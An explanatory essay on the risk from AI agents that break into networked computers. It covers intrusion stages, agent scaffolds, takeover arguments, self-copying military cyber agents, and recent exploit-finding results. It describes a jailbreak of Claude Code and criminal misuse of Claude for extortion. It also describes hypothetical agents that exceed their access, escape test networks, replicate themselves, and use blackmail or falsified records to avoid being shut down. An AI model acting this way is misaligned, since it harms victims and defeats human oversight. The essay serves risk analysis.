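# AI systems that break into networked computers better than people can: the risk and why it is hard to assess

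## How computers on a network are broken into, and what superhuman skill at it means

A cyberattack is an unauthorised action against a computer system that lets someone read or change its data or stop it from working. Criminals attack for money, governments for intelligence or sabotage, activists for a cause, and some people for the challenge. Until recently, all of them needed human experts for the difficult parts. Since 2025, AI systems have done some of those parts, and in a few cases nearly a whole attack, with little human help. Researchers disagree about how much danger this adds, and much of the disagreement depends on what an intrusion consists of and where a machine could be better at it than a person.

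### Flaws and fixes

The basic terms are easiest to explain with hotel door locks. About 3 million hotel doors in 131 countries have Saflok electronic locks, which guests open with a keycard. According to Dark Reading's *Millions of Hotel Rooms Worldwide Vulnerable to Door Lock Exploit*, seven researchers found a set of flaws in the locks in late summer 2022, after the brand had been on the market for more than three decades. With a pair of forged cards, they could open every room in a hotel.

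A flaw like this is called a vulnerability, which is a fault in software or its configuration that lets a person do something the system should forbid. The forged cards are an exploit, a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. While Dormakaba, the Swiss manufacturer, did not know about the flaws, they were zero-days and it could not fix them. A patch is a change to software that removes a vulnerability, and Dormakaba began rolling one out in November 2023.

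A patch gives no protection until someone installs it. Saflok's keycard locks have no internet connection, so a technician had to reprogram them door by door. By March 2024 hotels had updated or replaced only 36 per cent, leaving around 1.9 million doors exposed. In *Security Vulnerability in Saflok's RFID-Based Keycard Locks*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2024) guessed that many of the locks would stay vulnerable permanently.

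Attackers exploit the gap between the day a fix is available and the day the last machine has it. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a white paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, distinguishes bespoke tools, which skilled attackers build for a purpose and often around a zero-day, from commodity tools that anyone can download. Bespoke tools usually become commodity tools once their use is discovered, sometimes within a few days. At the time, a single zero-day could sell for hundreds of thousands of pounds, which suggests that the skill to find one was scarce.

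Schneier (2021) explains in *The Coming AI Hackers* that programmers make mistakes, both in deciding what a program should do and in writing it, and that a modern application contains hundreds if not thousands of them. Most are so obscure that users never encounter them, but attackers can trigger a few on purpose. The problem is worse in large programs, because many faults lie in the way parts of a program interact. Ten components can interact in 45 pairs and a hundred in 4,950, and Windows 10 had about 50 million lines of code. No team tests every combination in a system that large. Besides programmers' mistakes, NCSC counts as vulnerabilities legitimate features that attackers misuse and human errors, such as an administrator leaving a default password in place.

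### The stages of an intrusion

An attacker can rarely get what he wants through a single vulnerability. In March 2017 the Chinese military broke into Equifax, a US credit bureau, through a flaw in a web portal for consumer complaints. The complaints were of little interest to the intruders, but Schneier recounts that they moved from the portal to other parts of the network, where they found usernames and passwords that gave them access to still more of it. Over four months they downloaded personal information about 147 million people.

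In most serious intrusions, the attacker gains a first foothold, acquires more privileges, moves to other machines, and then pursues the goal. Security professionals divide this sequence in different ways. NCSC has four stages, while MITRE's *ATT&CK Matrix for Enterprise*, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, has fourteen headings, from reconnaissance to impact.

To get a foothold, the intruder studies the target and then takes control of one machine or account through an unpatched flaw, a guessable password, or an email that tricks an employee into opening something. To make this harder, defenders publish less about their systems, switch off unneeded services, filter traffic with firewalls, lock accounts after repeated failed logins, and patch quickly. The NCSC judges that such controls, applied consistently, defeat most attacks that rely on commodity tools, but it advises organisations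 to assume that an intruder with bespoke tools will get in.

Once inside, an intruder usually has only the limited rights of an ordinary employee, so he looks for an administrator's credentials or a second vulnerability that will raise his own privileges. The standard defence is "least privilege", which means giving each account only the rights its owner's work requires. CERT NZ, New Zealand's computer emergency response team, also recommends that administrators use separate accounts and computers for administrative work, so that breaking into an ordinary computer does not give an intruder access to the whole network.

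Intruders move to other machines during this search, because each new machine may hold credentials for the next. Defenders respond by segmenting the network, so that a computer in the sales office has no route to the payroll server. They also ask for a second proof of identity at login, so that a stolen password alone is not enough.

In the last stage, the intruder does what he came to do, such as copying data, redirecting payments, encrypting files for ransom or shutting the business down. By then the defender depends mostly on detection, which takes good logs, a clear idea of normal activity, and someone who follows up the alerts. Late detection can still prevent a lot of damage. NCSC describes a case at a large British company where network monitoring caught attackers early in this stage, while they were still mapping the network and picking out its most valuable users. They had already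 infected over 300 computers, and the clean-up was expensive. CERT NZ advises defenders to establish how far the intruder has got before they remove him, because some attackers who saw eviction coming have done their damage at once.

### What an AI agent is

A language model by itself produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program, the scaffold, runs it in a loop with tools such as a command line or a web browser. The model writes a command, and the scaffold executes it and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next command. The scaffold also supplies the instructions and some form of memory. On a long job, the record of past steps outgrows what the model can take in at once, so many scaffolds condense it along the way.

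The loop stops when the agent finishes or its budget runs out. Testers usually set the budget in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, and its size can decide whether an attempt succeeds. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines frontier models, and the security company Irregular. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and agents solved about 8 per cent of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million.

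Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5 per cent of the time at 2 million tokens and 30 per cent at 50 million. That increase spans a little over four and a half doublings, at between five and six points each. The next five or six points would need another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the five or six after that another 100 million. Even so, an average run at the 50-million limit cost only about $10. Older models gained less from a larger budget, while the newest kept improving beyond 100 million tokens, as The Decoder reported in 2026. AISI could not say precisely how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the scaffold.

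Networks suit such a system unusually well. Schneier argued in 2021 that for an AI to find its way around the rules of any system, it needs those rules in a form a computer can process, a defined goal, and feedback on how it is doing. Go meets all three conditions, but ice hockey doesn't, because thinking of curving the stick's blade took some knowledge of players' bodies and the flight of a puck. On a computer network, nearly everything the agent needs to see is text or can be turned into text, everything it needs to do is a command, and most commands produce a prompt and clear result, such as a login that works or fails. However, the agent may be unable to tell whether a security team has spotted it, and a lock with no internet connection still has to be opened in person.

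### Five ways to be better than people

An AI that hacks "better than people" could be faster, cheaper or cleverer without being all three. *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance* (Schneier, 2018) listed speed, scale and scope as the traditional strengths of computers. *Where AI Provides Value*, which Schneier wrote with Nathan Sanders in June 2025, listed those three and sophistication as the advantages AI in general has over people. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, which Schneier wrote with Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron that October, applied the list to hacking and argued that an agent has to excel at only one of the four to be useful.

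Speed is the simplest form of superhuman skill. In an August 2025 contest held by the US military research agency DARPA, seven teams' automated systems found 54 vulnerabilities in four hours of computing time.

Scale means doing in many places what a person does in one. The AI company XBOW reached the top of the US leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform where researchers report vulnerabilities, after submitting more than 1,000 of them in a few months. Scope means covering more kinds of work than any one person could, even if a specialist would do each of them better. The AI company Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its model Claude to run almost an entire extortion business. Claude explored and broke into the networks, chose which data to steal, worked out how much to demand, and wrote the threatening emails.

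Sophistication, the ability to take account of more interacting factors than a person can, came last. In 2016 a program called Mayhem won a DARPA contest in which machines hacked one another, then entered the human version of the same competition and lost badly, as Harvard Magazine recalled in 2023. Mayhem was fast but had few other strengths. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a recent exercise on a staging copy of the institute's own cloud platform. An agent started with an ordinary researcher's access and reached other users' data by chaining five independent steps. The institute's engineers could follow the path afterwards but thought that routine review would probably have missed it. It is unknown whether the agent was better than a first-rate human intruder, because AISI did not set one the same task.

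The models also fell short of people in the same exercise. When asked only to read the source code and list its faults, they reported many "high" and "critical" problems that an experienced engineer judged minor, impossible to exploit, or the result of deliberate choices. Sorting through these reports took so much expert time that this method, the easiest to start, became the most laborious. The agent was not especially stealthy either. A basic alerting product missed it, but AISI's more advanced monitoring flagged some of its behaviour, including repeated attempts to assume credentials.

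Cost is a fifth sense, since few criminals will be tempted by an attack that costs more than it brings in. The five-step path took under £150 in tokens. Failed runs also cost money, so the relevant figure is cost per success, which is the price of all attempts divided by the number that worked. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take people 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, so each success cost more than three times as much as an average run. Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, calculated that at the prices of the time a human expert would have done the job more cheaply, faster and more reliably. If Bowley's calculation is right, the most capable hacking model tested by then was worse value than a human expert, though models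 and prices have changed since.

Schneier notes that an attacker with a fixed amount of computing power generally has to give up scale to gain sophistication. A billion tokens is enough for 20 attempts at 50 million each or 500 attempts at 2 million. Someone after a hardened target, a system with strong and well-maintained security controls, would choose the 20 longer attempts. A criminal content to rob any firm that has neglected its patches would probably choose the 500, and an agent of middling skill may be good enough for that.

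### Attacks that someone orders and attacks that nobody does

In the extortion case, a person wanted the break-ins and used an AI to carry them out. This is a directed attack, and it remains one even if the person only names the victim and leaves the rest to the agent. States also direct such attacks. According to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, Anthropic assessed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had jailbroken Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Jailbreaking a model means getting around its training to refuse harmful requests. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations around the world, according to Quartz.

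An attack is unordered when nobody asked for it. Schneier told Harvard Magazine that this possibility worried him more, because a break-in that nobody intended may also go unnoticed. He gave the example of a programmer who wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into things and rewarded it for not triggering its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no sensors at the rear. Similarly, an agent on a network that needs a file for an innocent task but lacks permission to read it might come across a colleague's password and use it, without malice on its part or anyone else's.

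Some attacks fall between ordered and unordered. Suppose a tester tells an agent to attack a practice network, and the agent gets out and breaks into a real company. The tester ordered an attack, but not on the company. An attack should count as ordered only if the people in charge of the agent wanted that particular system broken into, so this one is unordered.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a survey of the evidence by independent experts, sorts the risks of AI into misuse, malfunction and systemic risks, and it treats cyberattacks as misuse, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). That category fits attacks that a user orders, but attacks that a model carries out unasked belong more naturally under malfunction, though the victim's logs might look the same. Refusal training and account checks work against users with bad intentions but offer much less protection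 when the user has asked for something harmless. The risk then depends heavily on the model's propensity, which is how likely it is to take a harmful action that it is able to take.

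## The argument that this skill is a danger of its own kind

People have broken into computers for decades, and societies have absorbed the damage. The argument that AI could change this has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Vital services such as power, water, hospitals, banks and communications run on networked computers.
2. Those computers have more vulnerabilities than their owners can remove.
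3. An AI could find and exploit the vulnerabilities faster than people can respond.
4. Control of computers brings money, information, computing power and influence over people.
5. Therefore an AI with this one skill could cause very large harm, even if it had no robot body and were no cleverer than people at anything else.

Two arguments support this conclusion. The first is that an attacker could shut down vital services directly, without needing money or influence. The second is that it could use captured computers to build up its own power without attacking those services. Some objections defeat only one of these arguments. Both apply whatever the attacker's motive, and whether or not anyone ordered the attack.

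### How the argument took shape

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that improves itself until it can take over the world. *Superintelligence 8*, Katja Grace's summary of the relevant chapter for an online reading group, lists six "superpowers" that would help it. One is hacking, which the AI could use to steal hardware, money and infrastructure and to escape human control. The others are strategy, social manipulation, technology research, making money and improving its own intelligence. Bostrom counted an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation.

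The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom had compared a supercomputer's power over people to a person's power over a mouse. Davis asked whether it might be more like an elephant's power over a mouse, since elephants have far bigger brains than mice but do not rule them.

One way round Davis's objection is to start from particular abilities instead of intelligence. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, pointed out that superintelligence worries people because it would include whatever abilities a takeover requires, so an AI with only those abilities would be worrying too. Sotala called them "crucial capabilities" and gave cyberwarfare, biological warfare and social manipulation as examples. The published chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios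 of Catastrophic AI Risk*, adds that they could emerge anywhere between narrow AI and superintelligence. By this argument, skill at hacking is a danger in its own right, and how much skill an attacker needs depends on how good the defences are.

Schneier's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021) describes AI hackers that need neither runaway self-improvement nor evil intent on anyone's part. Schneier called the change they would bring a difference in kind, while admitting to a bit of hyperbole, but he used "hacking" to cover tax codes and financial markets as well as software. He also expected specialised programs to do the hacking, because he thought useful general AI was probably decades away. However, Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete AISI's simulated company attack, was a general-purpose model.

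A year later, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post by Holden Karnofsky on the blog Cold Takes, argued that AIs no more capable than people could still defeat humanity if there were enough of them. Karnofsky estimated that the computing power needed to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. We would worry if that many skilled people on another planet were attacking civilisation over the internet, and Karnofsky saw no reason to worry less about AIs without bodies. The essay is good support for the claim that an attacker needs no body, but weaker support for the claim that hacking alone is enough, because its AIs can do almost anything a remote worker can.

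Many readers found such arguments hard to judge because they did not explain how the AI would win. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, a 2022 blog essay, complained that writers on AI risk had said little about this and had focused mostly on whether a dangerous AI would arrive and what it would want. Those who did describe a victory tended to rely on self-replicating nanotechnology, an intelligence explosion or the power to talk anyone into anything. One defence of the vagueness is that nobody can predict a cleverer opponent's moves, just as a Go player may be sure of losing to a program without knowing how. The essay accepted this for software, where attackers had recently taken over phones through an obsolete, nearly forgotten image format. The defence is less convincing for the physical world, whose laws we roughly know. We can foresee that an AI short of resources would begin with hacking,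 bribery and impersonation.

A set of scenarios from 2023 about an imagined model of 2030 supplied some of the missing detail. In one, a user leaves the model collecting facts about physics for several weeks, and it starts breaking into other people's computers to collect them faster. In another, a government trains a model to attack a single target and to run smaller copies of itself on the machines it captures. A few copies lose the restriction on targets, which helps them spread, and they permanently lock people out of their devices. Bostrom and Karnofsky had left out this second possibility, that a deliberate attack can turn into one nobody ordered. Each scenario came with an estimate, between 3 and 20 per cent, of the chance that something like it was possible.

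*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) still found a notable lack of step-by-step accounts of how AI could get from its present abilities to a catastrophe.

### Weapons that copy themselves

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to give such an account for hacking. A MAICA is an AI agent that plans and carries out military cyber operations entirely by itself. Dubber and Lazar think two groups of researchers had overlooked these agents, because those who worry about losing control of AI were waiting for superintelligence and those who study military AI were looking at "killer robots".

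The threat from a MAICA depends much more on its ability to copy itself than on its intelligence. A robot stops without fuel, ammunition and maintenance, so one that escapes control resembles an industrial accident. Software needs none of these and can copy itself. A MAICA in a single rack of a data centre would be as easy to stop as a robot, but once it had spread across networks in many countries, defenders would have to find every copy.

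To show that such an agent is feasible, Dubber and Lazar went through a seven-stage model of a cyberattack from the arms company Lockheed Martin. They found existing AI tools for every stage except the last, in which the attacker pursues the actual goal and needs judgement. In their example, a state tells the agent to disrupt an election. The agent learns from stolen documents that officials print the voter rolls a week before polling day, and it destroys the records the day before printing. No AI could reliably plan like this in mid-2025, and Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a MAICA. The gap has since narrowed. Joshua Saxe, who founded Meta's team for testing models' hacking skills, told ChinaTalk in 2026 that models could manage the whole sequence of an attack, though not stealthily, when two years earlier they could manage perhaps half of the first step.

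States have two reasons to build MAICAs. They could coerce another country by threatening its electricity, fuel and water. They could also have the system retaliate automatically after an enemy had killed or cut off their government, like the "dead hand" systems that nuclear powers have discussed since the 1980s. This second use would appeal most to countries that cannot afford nuclear weapons. Dubber and Lazar expect rivalry to push states into fielding MAICAs before testing them properly. This is the most speculative part of their case. A weapon that spreads by itself can spread back to the country that released it, which gives even a reckless government some reason to wait.

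Dubber and Lazar doubt that states could agree to ban these systems, because cyber weapons are cheap and deniable, and showing an inspector an exploit destroys its value. They also worry that a ban would make defenders complacent. Code also leaks. After a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA), criminals soon began using them. Dubber and Lazar would rather limit the spread of the technology, build defensive AI and keep manual backups for vital services.

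### Systems that an intruder cannot reach

An obvious objection to the claim that vital services run on networked computers is that some of the most dangerous machines are not on a network. Nintil notes that operators generally keep the controls of nuclear power stations off the internet, a separation called an air gap. Air gaps sometimes fail. In 2010 the Stuxnet malware wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant that had no internet connection, but somebody had to plug in an infected USB drive. Nintil knew of no demonstration, even a theoretical one, of an attacker taking over a disconnected computer without such help. An AI without a body would have to deceive or bribe an employee, which is possible but slow, and difficult to repeat at many sites.

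Plenty of other equipment is easier to reach than people assume. On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers got into internet-connected refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets and heated some units to 50°C. Food spoiled, equipment broke and some shops reported fires, according to Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water*. Nobody has confirmed that AI played a part. Hackers also got into the control systems of some US water companies in 2026, according to Antena 3's *Atacurile cibernetice cu inteligență artificială au început deja*, which cites a Financial Times report.

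Neither case shows that a power grid would be as easy to attack, since designs and protections differ a good deal. But an air gap can't protect banks and communications companies, because their services exist only on a network. The premise holds for much of what a modern country depends on, and for the rest someone has to check each site.

### Flaws that owners do not remove

Both sides of the argument agree that software is full of flaws. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in an open letter that attackers equipped with AI could exploit old bugs, missed updates, excessive permissions and ageing systems, according to ynet's *ענקיות הטכנולוגיה באזהרה משותפת*. Hospitals and water plants are among the most vulnerable, because many run old systems with few security staff. Some signatories sell AI models or defences against them, but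 independent findings also support the warning. In the same month US researchers used OpenAI's and Google's models to find vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites. Adevărul's *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești* reports that some had gone unnoticed for more than ten years.

Defenders can run the same tools first, and Saxe thinks they have gained more from AI than attackers so far. But fixing flaws in a hurry also does damage. US officials linked a rush of software updates to outages at Microsoft, in American air traffic and on an internal NSA network. The argument may also work with a weaker premise, because a hospital that never got round to removing a flaw is as exposed to attack as one that was unable to remove it.

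Nintil pointed out that everyone on the internet was already under constant attack. If flaws have always outnumbered fixes and the world has kept running, flaws alone cannot be the danger. Something else must have limited the harm, most likely the shortage of people skilled enough to exploit those flaws. The argument therefore depends heavily on what an AI can do that those people could not.

### Seizing the internet "in moments"

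Long before any model could find serious vulnerabilities, members of an online forum disagreed about whether a superhuman AI could spread throughout the internet moments after connecting to it. Those who thought it could pointed out that petty criminals working alone already infect enormous numbers of machines. Finding a vulnerability and preparing an exploit is slow, but an attacker can do both in advance. Each takeover then takes milliseconds, and every captured machine can attack others.

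The sceptics replied that even the NSA, with its staff and stolen secrets, could not take over the internet in moments. They argued that different equipment needs different exploits, so a flaw in Windows would not help an attacker break into a router. An AI could hardly prepare for software it had never seen, they said, and searching a whole operating system for flaws would take an infeasible amount of computing. The other side answered that an attacker needs only one flaw in a system, that popular software is easy to obtain and study, and that automated analysis had already found 18 unknown vulnerabilities in the core of the Linux operating system.

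The sceptics were wrong about computing power. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser without human help. The sceptics' doubts that an attack could take only "moments" have held up better, because preparation still takes time, even if the victim does not notice it. One of the believers thought a few minutes would be enough to take over most of the world's connected computers, provided the attacker did not mind being noticed. Being noticed would be a serious problem for an AI trying to build up power quietly, but would matter very little if the AI only had to break things.

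An AI that spreads also needs computers that can run it. Nintil calculated that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, needed about 350 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Splitting a model across many home computers would make it very slow, because the pieces would have to exchange data over the internet. The AI could therefore use only large data centres, and a handful of companies own most of those and guard them well. Carl Shulman, who reviewed the essay, thought the delay was manageable and that an intruder could take over part of a data centre without its owner noticing. Another reviewer cited a simulation in which training large models across eight cities on three continents was at most three and a half times slower, but that simulation used specialised processors. Systems engineers consulted about the imagined model of 2030 expected a network of hijacked consumer machines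 to be about a thousand times less efficient than proper AI hardware.

Smaller models have since weakened Nintil's objection, as the essay allowed they might. Saxe told ChinaTalk that a recent 32-billion-parameter model, already trained to act as an agent, could probably run on a laptop. Saxe expects that in another twelve to eighteen months, a model on similarly modest hardware could automate intrusions fairly well. Such a model would be less capable than the best models but much more portable.

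Dubber and Lazar discuss two further objections. The first is that autonomous agents are fragile, because they mishandle unfamiliar situations and defenders can feed them false information. They answer that computer traffic follows strict, labelled formats, so an agent has less to misread than a robot does. In 2017 the worms WannaCry and NotPetya, tiny programs that could not adapt, spread around the world and did more than $14 billion of damage. The second objection is that a large model would be noticed when it copied itself. In reply, they cite several thefts in which hundreds of gigabytes left a network before anyone reacted. These replies show that big attacks can happen, but not that defenders would fail to recover. The internet survived NotPetya, which was conspicuous because it spread so fast.

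### What control of a computer is worth

Turning stolen access into money is the best-documented step. In 2021, according to Nintil, a meat-packing company paid $11 million to get its US operation running again, and an American pipeline operator paid $5 million. In 2026, hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency platform Binance, which Antena 3 describes as the largest theft in history.

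Turning money into lasting power is harder, and the standard objection is that people can unplug the servers. Karnofsky replies on Cold Takes that AIs could use payment, deceit or blackmail to recruit human allies, who would rent servers and property in their own names. AIs could also falsify a company's records so that its machines appear to be doing the company's work. To shut the AIs down, people would have to realise something is wrong and know which computers to switch off.

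This is plausible, but most of it is not hacking. Recruiting accomplices takes persuasion, and running a secret business takes management. In one of Nintil's own scenarios, an AI founds a company under a stolen identity, hires an assistant who never meets the "founder", and builds robots until the factory can run without people. Nintil was unsure this would work, since building good robots usually takes trial and error and experts on site. Without exotic technology, an AI needs either willing humans or a large number of robots to gain any real advantage. So the claim that one skill is enough looks false for an AI trying to build up power. This is less comforting than it sounds, because general-purpose models do have several of the other skills, as the extortion case of August 2025 showed.

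### The "cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came

An attacker who only wants to do damage needs no allies or factories, but taking over a computer must give them control of something physical. The historical record favours the sceptics. Since the early 2000s, people in American national security have warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", a surprise attack through computers with the effect of a military strike. Saxe, a former contractor for DARPA and the NSA, told ChinaTalk that the results of cyberattacks had disappointed the world's militaries. Stuxnet may have been the high point, and as Saxe remembers it, it disabled a couple of hundred centrifuges. When Russian hackers cut off power to a couple of hundred thousand Ukrainians, the operators switched to manual control and restored it in four hours. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Saxe, observed that Russia had achieved far more by bombing power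 plants.

Saxe had no single explanation and wondered why anyone had expected more. Engineers often leave a manual fallback in physical systems, and AI does not remove it. A shortage of skilled attackers may also have played a part, and AI could end that shortage. Saxe asked what would happen if Russia cut the power in a hundred places at once during an invasion. A crew that can restart one region by hand may be unable to help the other ninety-nine. Schneider added that much modern military equipment has no manual fallback.

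But the best-funded attackers may never have been short of people. Saxe estimated that perhaps a few dozen people were behind one famous Chinese operation, and he expects AI to help second-rank states and armed groups more, because they never had such a team. Great powers also have good reasons not to cut off each other's hospitals in peacetime, whatever their tools, though those reasons are much weaker in a war.

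The failed predictions are strong evidence against equating a break-in with destruction. They are weaker evidence about hundreds of simultaneous attacks, because nobody has had the staff to attempt them. They are also a reason to distrust forecasts with specific dates, including recent ones. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. In October Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI company Elicit, called AI-powered attacks on power, finance or water plausible within a year and advised people to prepare for two weeks of disruption.

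Robert Lee, chief executive of the industrial security company Dragos, is one of many specialists who think such scenarios distract from attacks that people are already making with AI's help. According to Antena 3, Lee thinks the danger is smaller than people like to imagine but greater than most of them realise. Charl van der Walt of the security company Orange Cyberdefense has found no fully automated AI attack among the extortion cases his team analysed. Both men know a great deal about present attacks, but that experience would not reveal a threat that does not yet exist.

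### What separates it from cybercrime and from other AI risks

Ordinary cybercrime grows mostly by recruiting people. Van der Walt's team counted about 1,500 extortion incidents in 2020 and 7,100 in 2025, according to Adevărul, while the number of active groups rose from 33 to 114. That is about 45 incidents per group in 2020 and 62 in 2025, so most of the increase came from new groups. With capable agents, an existing group could multiply its attacks without hiring anyone. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes this as scaling with computing power instead of personnel.

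It would also be harder to tell who was responsible. Csernatoni and Pawlak, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, mention 17,000 people who each controlled nearly ninety agents on average, and argue that such ratios make identity and accountability much harder to trace. Police can sometimes arrest a gang, and a company can pay it to stop, but an agent that attacks by mistake may have nobody behind it to arrest or pay. Saxe worries much less about such accidents than about people who mean harm, but the same defences would have to work against both.

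This threat depends on fewer assumptions than AI risk in general. It requires no new physics, no laboratory and no mind superior to ours in every respect, and a person can supply the bad intentions. It is also easier to investigate. Inspectors can check which water plants can be reached from the internet, and researchers can count unpatched machines and time an agent against human experts. Police and insurers have records of what stolen access is worth. Much less is known about whether an AI could keep control of enough captured computers to keep itself running, or whether many disruptions at once would cause damage a country could not repair. The answers depend partly on how defenders behave under pressure, which nobody can test at full scale without causing the disaster.

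The argument depends partly on how "catastrophe" is defined. Sotala defines it as serious damage to human well-being worldwide, with at least ten million deaths. Dubber and Lazar use a looser standard, "enormous losses", and put the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed well over 200,000 people, near the bottom of the scale. A winter attack on a continent's power supply might meet their definition but fall far short of Sotala's.

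## Finding unknown flaws and turning them into working attacks

Breaking into a well-made program requires finding a flaw and then turning it into an exploit that works on someone else's machine. Fewer people could do the second step, so a shortage of that skill may have limited the harm from software flaws so far. AI models also mostly failed at it until early 2026.

### Why a crash is not yet an attack

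Many flaws first show up as a crash. A researcher gives a program a malformed input, such as a corrupted video file, and the program stops. Security teams automated this years ago with fuzzing, which means feeding a program millions of random inputs and watching for crashes. A crash proves that a fault exists, and it may be all an attacker needs to shut down a service. To take control, an attacker has to make the program fail in a particular way, so that it reveals or changes data the attacker chooses and finally runs the attacker's instructions.

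Modern software makes it difficult to turn a flaw into a working attack. It shuffles where things are stored in memory every time it starts, so an attacker can't predict where anything is. Browsers also run the code in web pages inside a sandbox, a closed-off area meant to stop a fault from affecting the rest of the machine. An attacker may need a separate flaw to get past each barrier. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides the work into 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty line of code to taking full control, and argues that each stage demands different skills. A working exploit is also worth money apart from the discovery of the flaw. Google pays $10,000 to the first researcher who submits one for a flaw in its browser engine, even if the flaw is already public.

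Making an exploit reliable adds to the difficulty. An attacker may get only one attempt before the defenders notice, so an exploit that works one time in three is worth much less than one that works every time.

### Reading, guessing, testing and revising

A model finds flaws and turns them into attacks using the same loop that agents use for other tasks. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers set this up. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and ask the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code and guesses where a programmer may have relied on something that isn't always true, for example that a counter will never get very large. It runs the program to test the guess, revises it and tries again. At the end it either reports that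 it found nothing or describes the flaw and provides an input that triggers it. For a large program, the researchers run many copies of the model on different files, and a final copy filters out the trivial reports.

Writing an exploit uses the same loop with a different goal. The model proposes a way to get one step further, tries it, examines where it failed and changes the plan. Much of this work is tedious, which is less of an obstacle for a machine than for a person.

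The method depends heavily on testing. Standard tools can detect when a program misuses its memory, so a model can check whether a suspected flaw is real. When Anthropic sent Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, 112 bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, every one was real. By contrast, in AISI's cloud exercise, models that only read the code produced many dubious "critical" findings. The method should therefore work best on flaws with an obvious symptom, and less well where someone has to judge whether the software's behaviour is wrong.

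A model that reads the code can also find flaws that fuzzing misses, because random inputs may never produce the rare condition that triggers a flaw. Claude Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a video library that researchers have fuzzed so heavily that there are papers on how to do it. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and also found several other important flaws. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the 16-year-old flaw would be hard to exploit.

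### From finding flaws to exploiting them

In 2025 the best-known successes were in finding flaws, including XBOW's on HackerOne and those of the teams in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August. According to Schneier, Google's Big Sleep found dozens of flaws in open-source projects that same month. These results showed that machines could search widely and quickly, but not that they could defeat the protections of a modern browser.

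As late as March 2026, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. In one experiment, it tried to exploit flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs the programs in web pages, and succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, that model produced 181 working exploits. Mozilla had already fixed the flaws, and the exploits took over the engine running on its own, not a complete browser with all its defences. But both models faced the same task, and the difference is too large to be due to luck.

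A broader test gave a similar result. Carlini and colleagues ran the models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into roughly a thousand open-source projects, and graded the worst crash from each run on a five-step severity scale. Opus 4.6 got past the second step once. Mythos Preview reached the top step, complete control of what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets.

Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. The flaw would let an attacker crash machines remotely and repeatedly. The run that found it cost under $50, but it was one of a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The total is the fairer figure, and it is still low compared with the 2016 price of a zero-day, though a remote crash is worth less than an exploit that gives control.

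The model still failed to exploit some flaws. It found one in software that cloud companies use to keep customers' systems apart. The flaw might have let one customer interfere with the host machine, but the model could not build a working attack.

Anthropic reports that engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to run code on someone else's machine, left it overnight and had a complete exploit in the morning. Anthropic also says it never explicitly trained the model for this work, and that the skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, any company that builds a good enough programming model will probably find that it can also write exploits, even if the company didn't intend that.

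Much of this was hard for outsiders to check in April 2026, because makers had yet to patch more than 99 per cent of the flaws and Anthropic withheld the details. Anthropic published digital fingerprints of the withheld documents so that it could later prove it had not made them up. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics questioned the alarm over Mythos Preview because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks and caused much less alarm at launch. But many tests at the time gave full marks for causing a crash, so two models could tie on such a test while differing greatly in what they could do next.

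### ExploitBench

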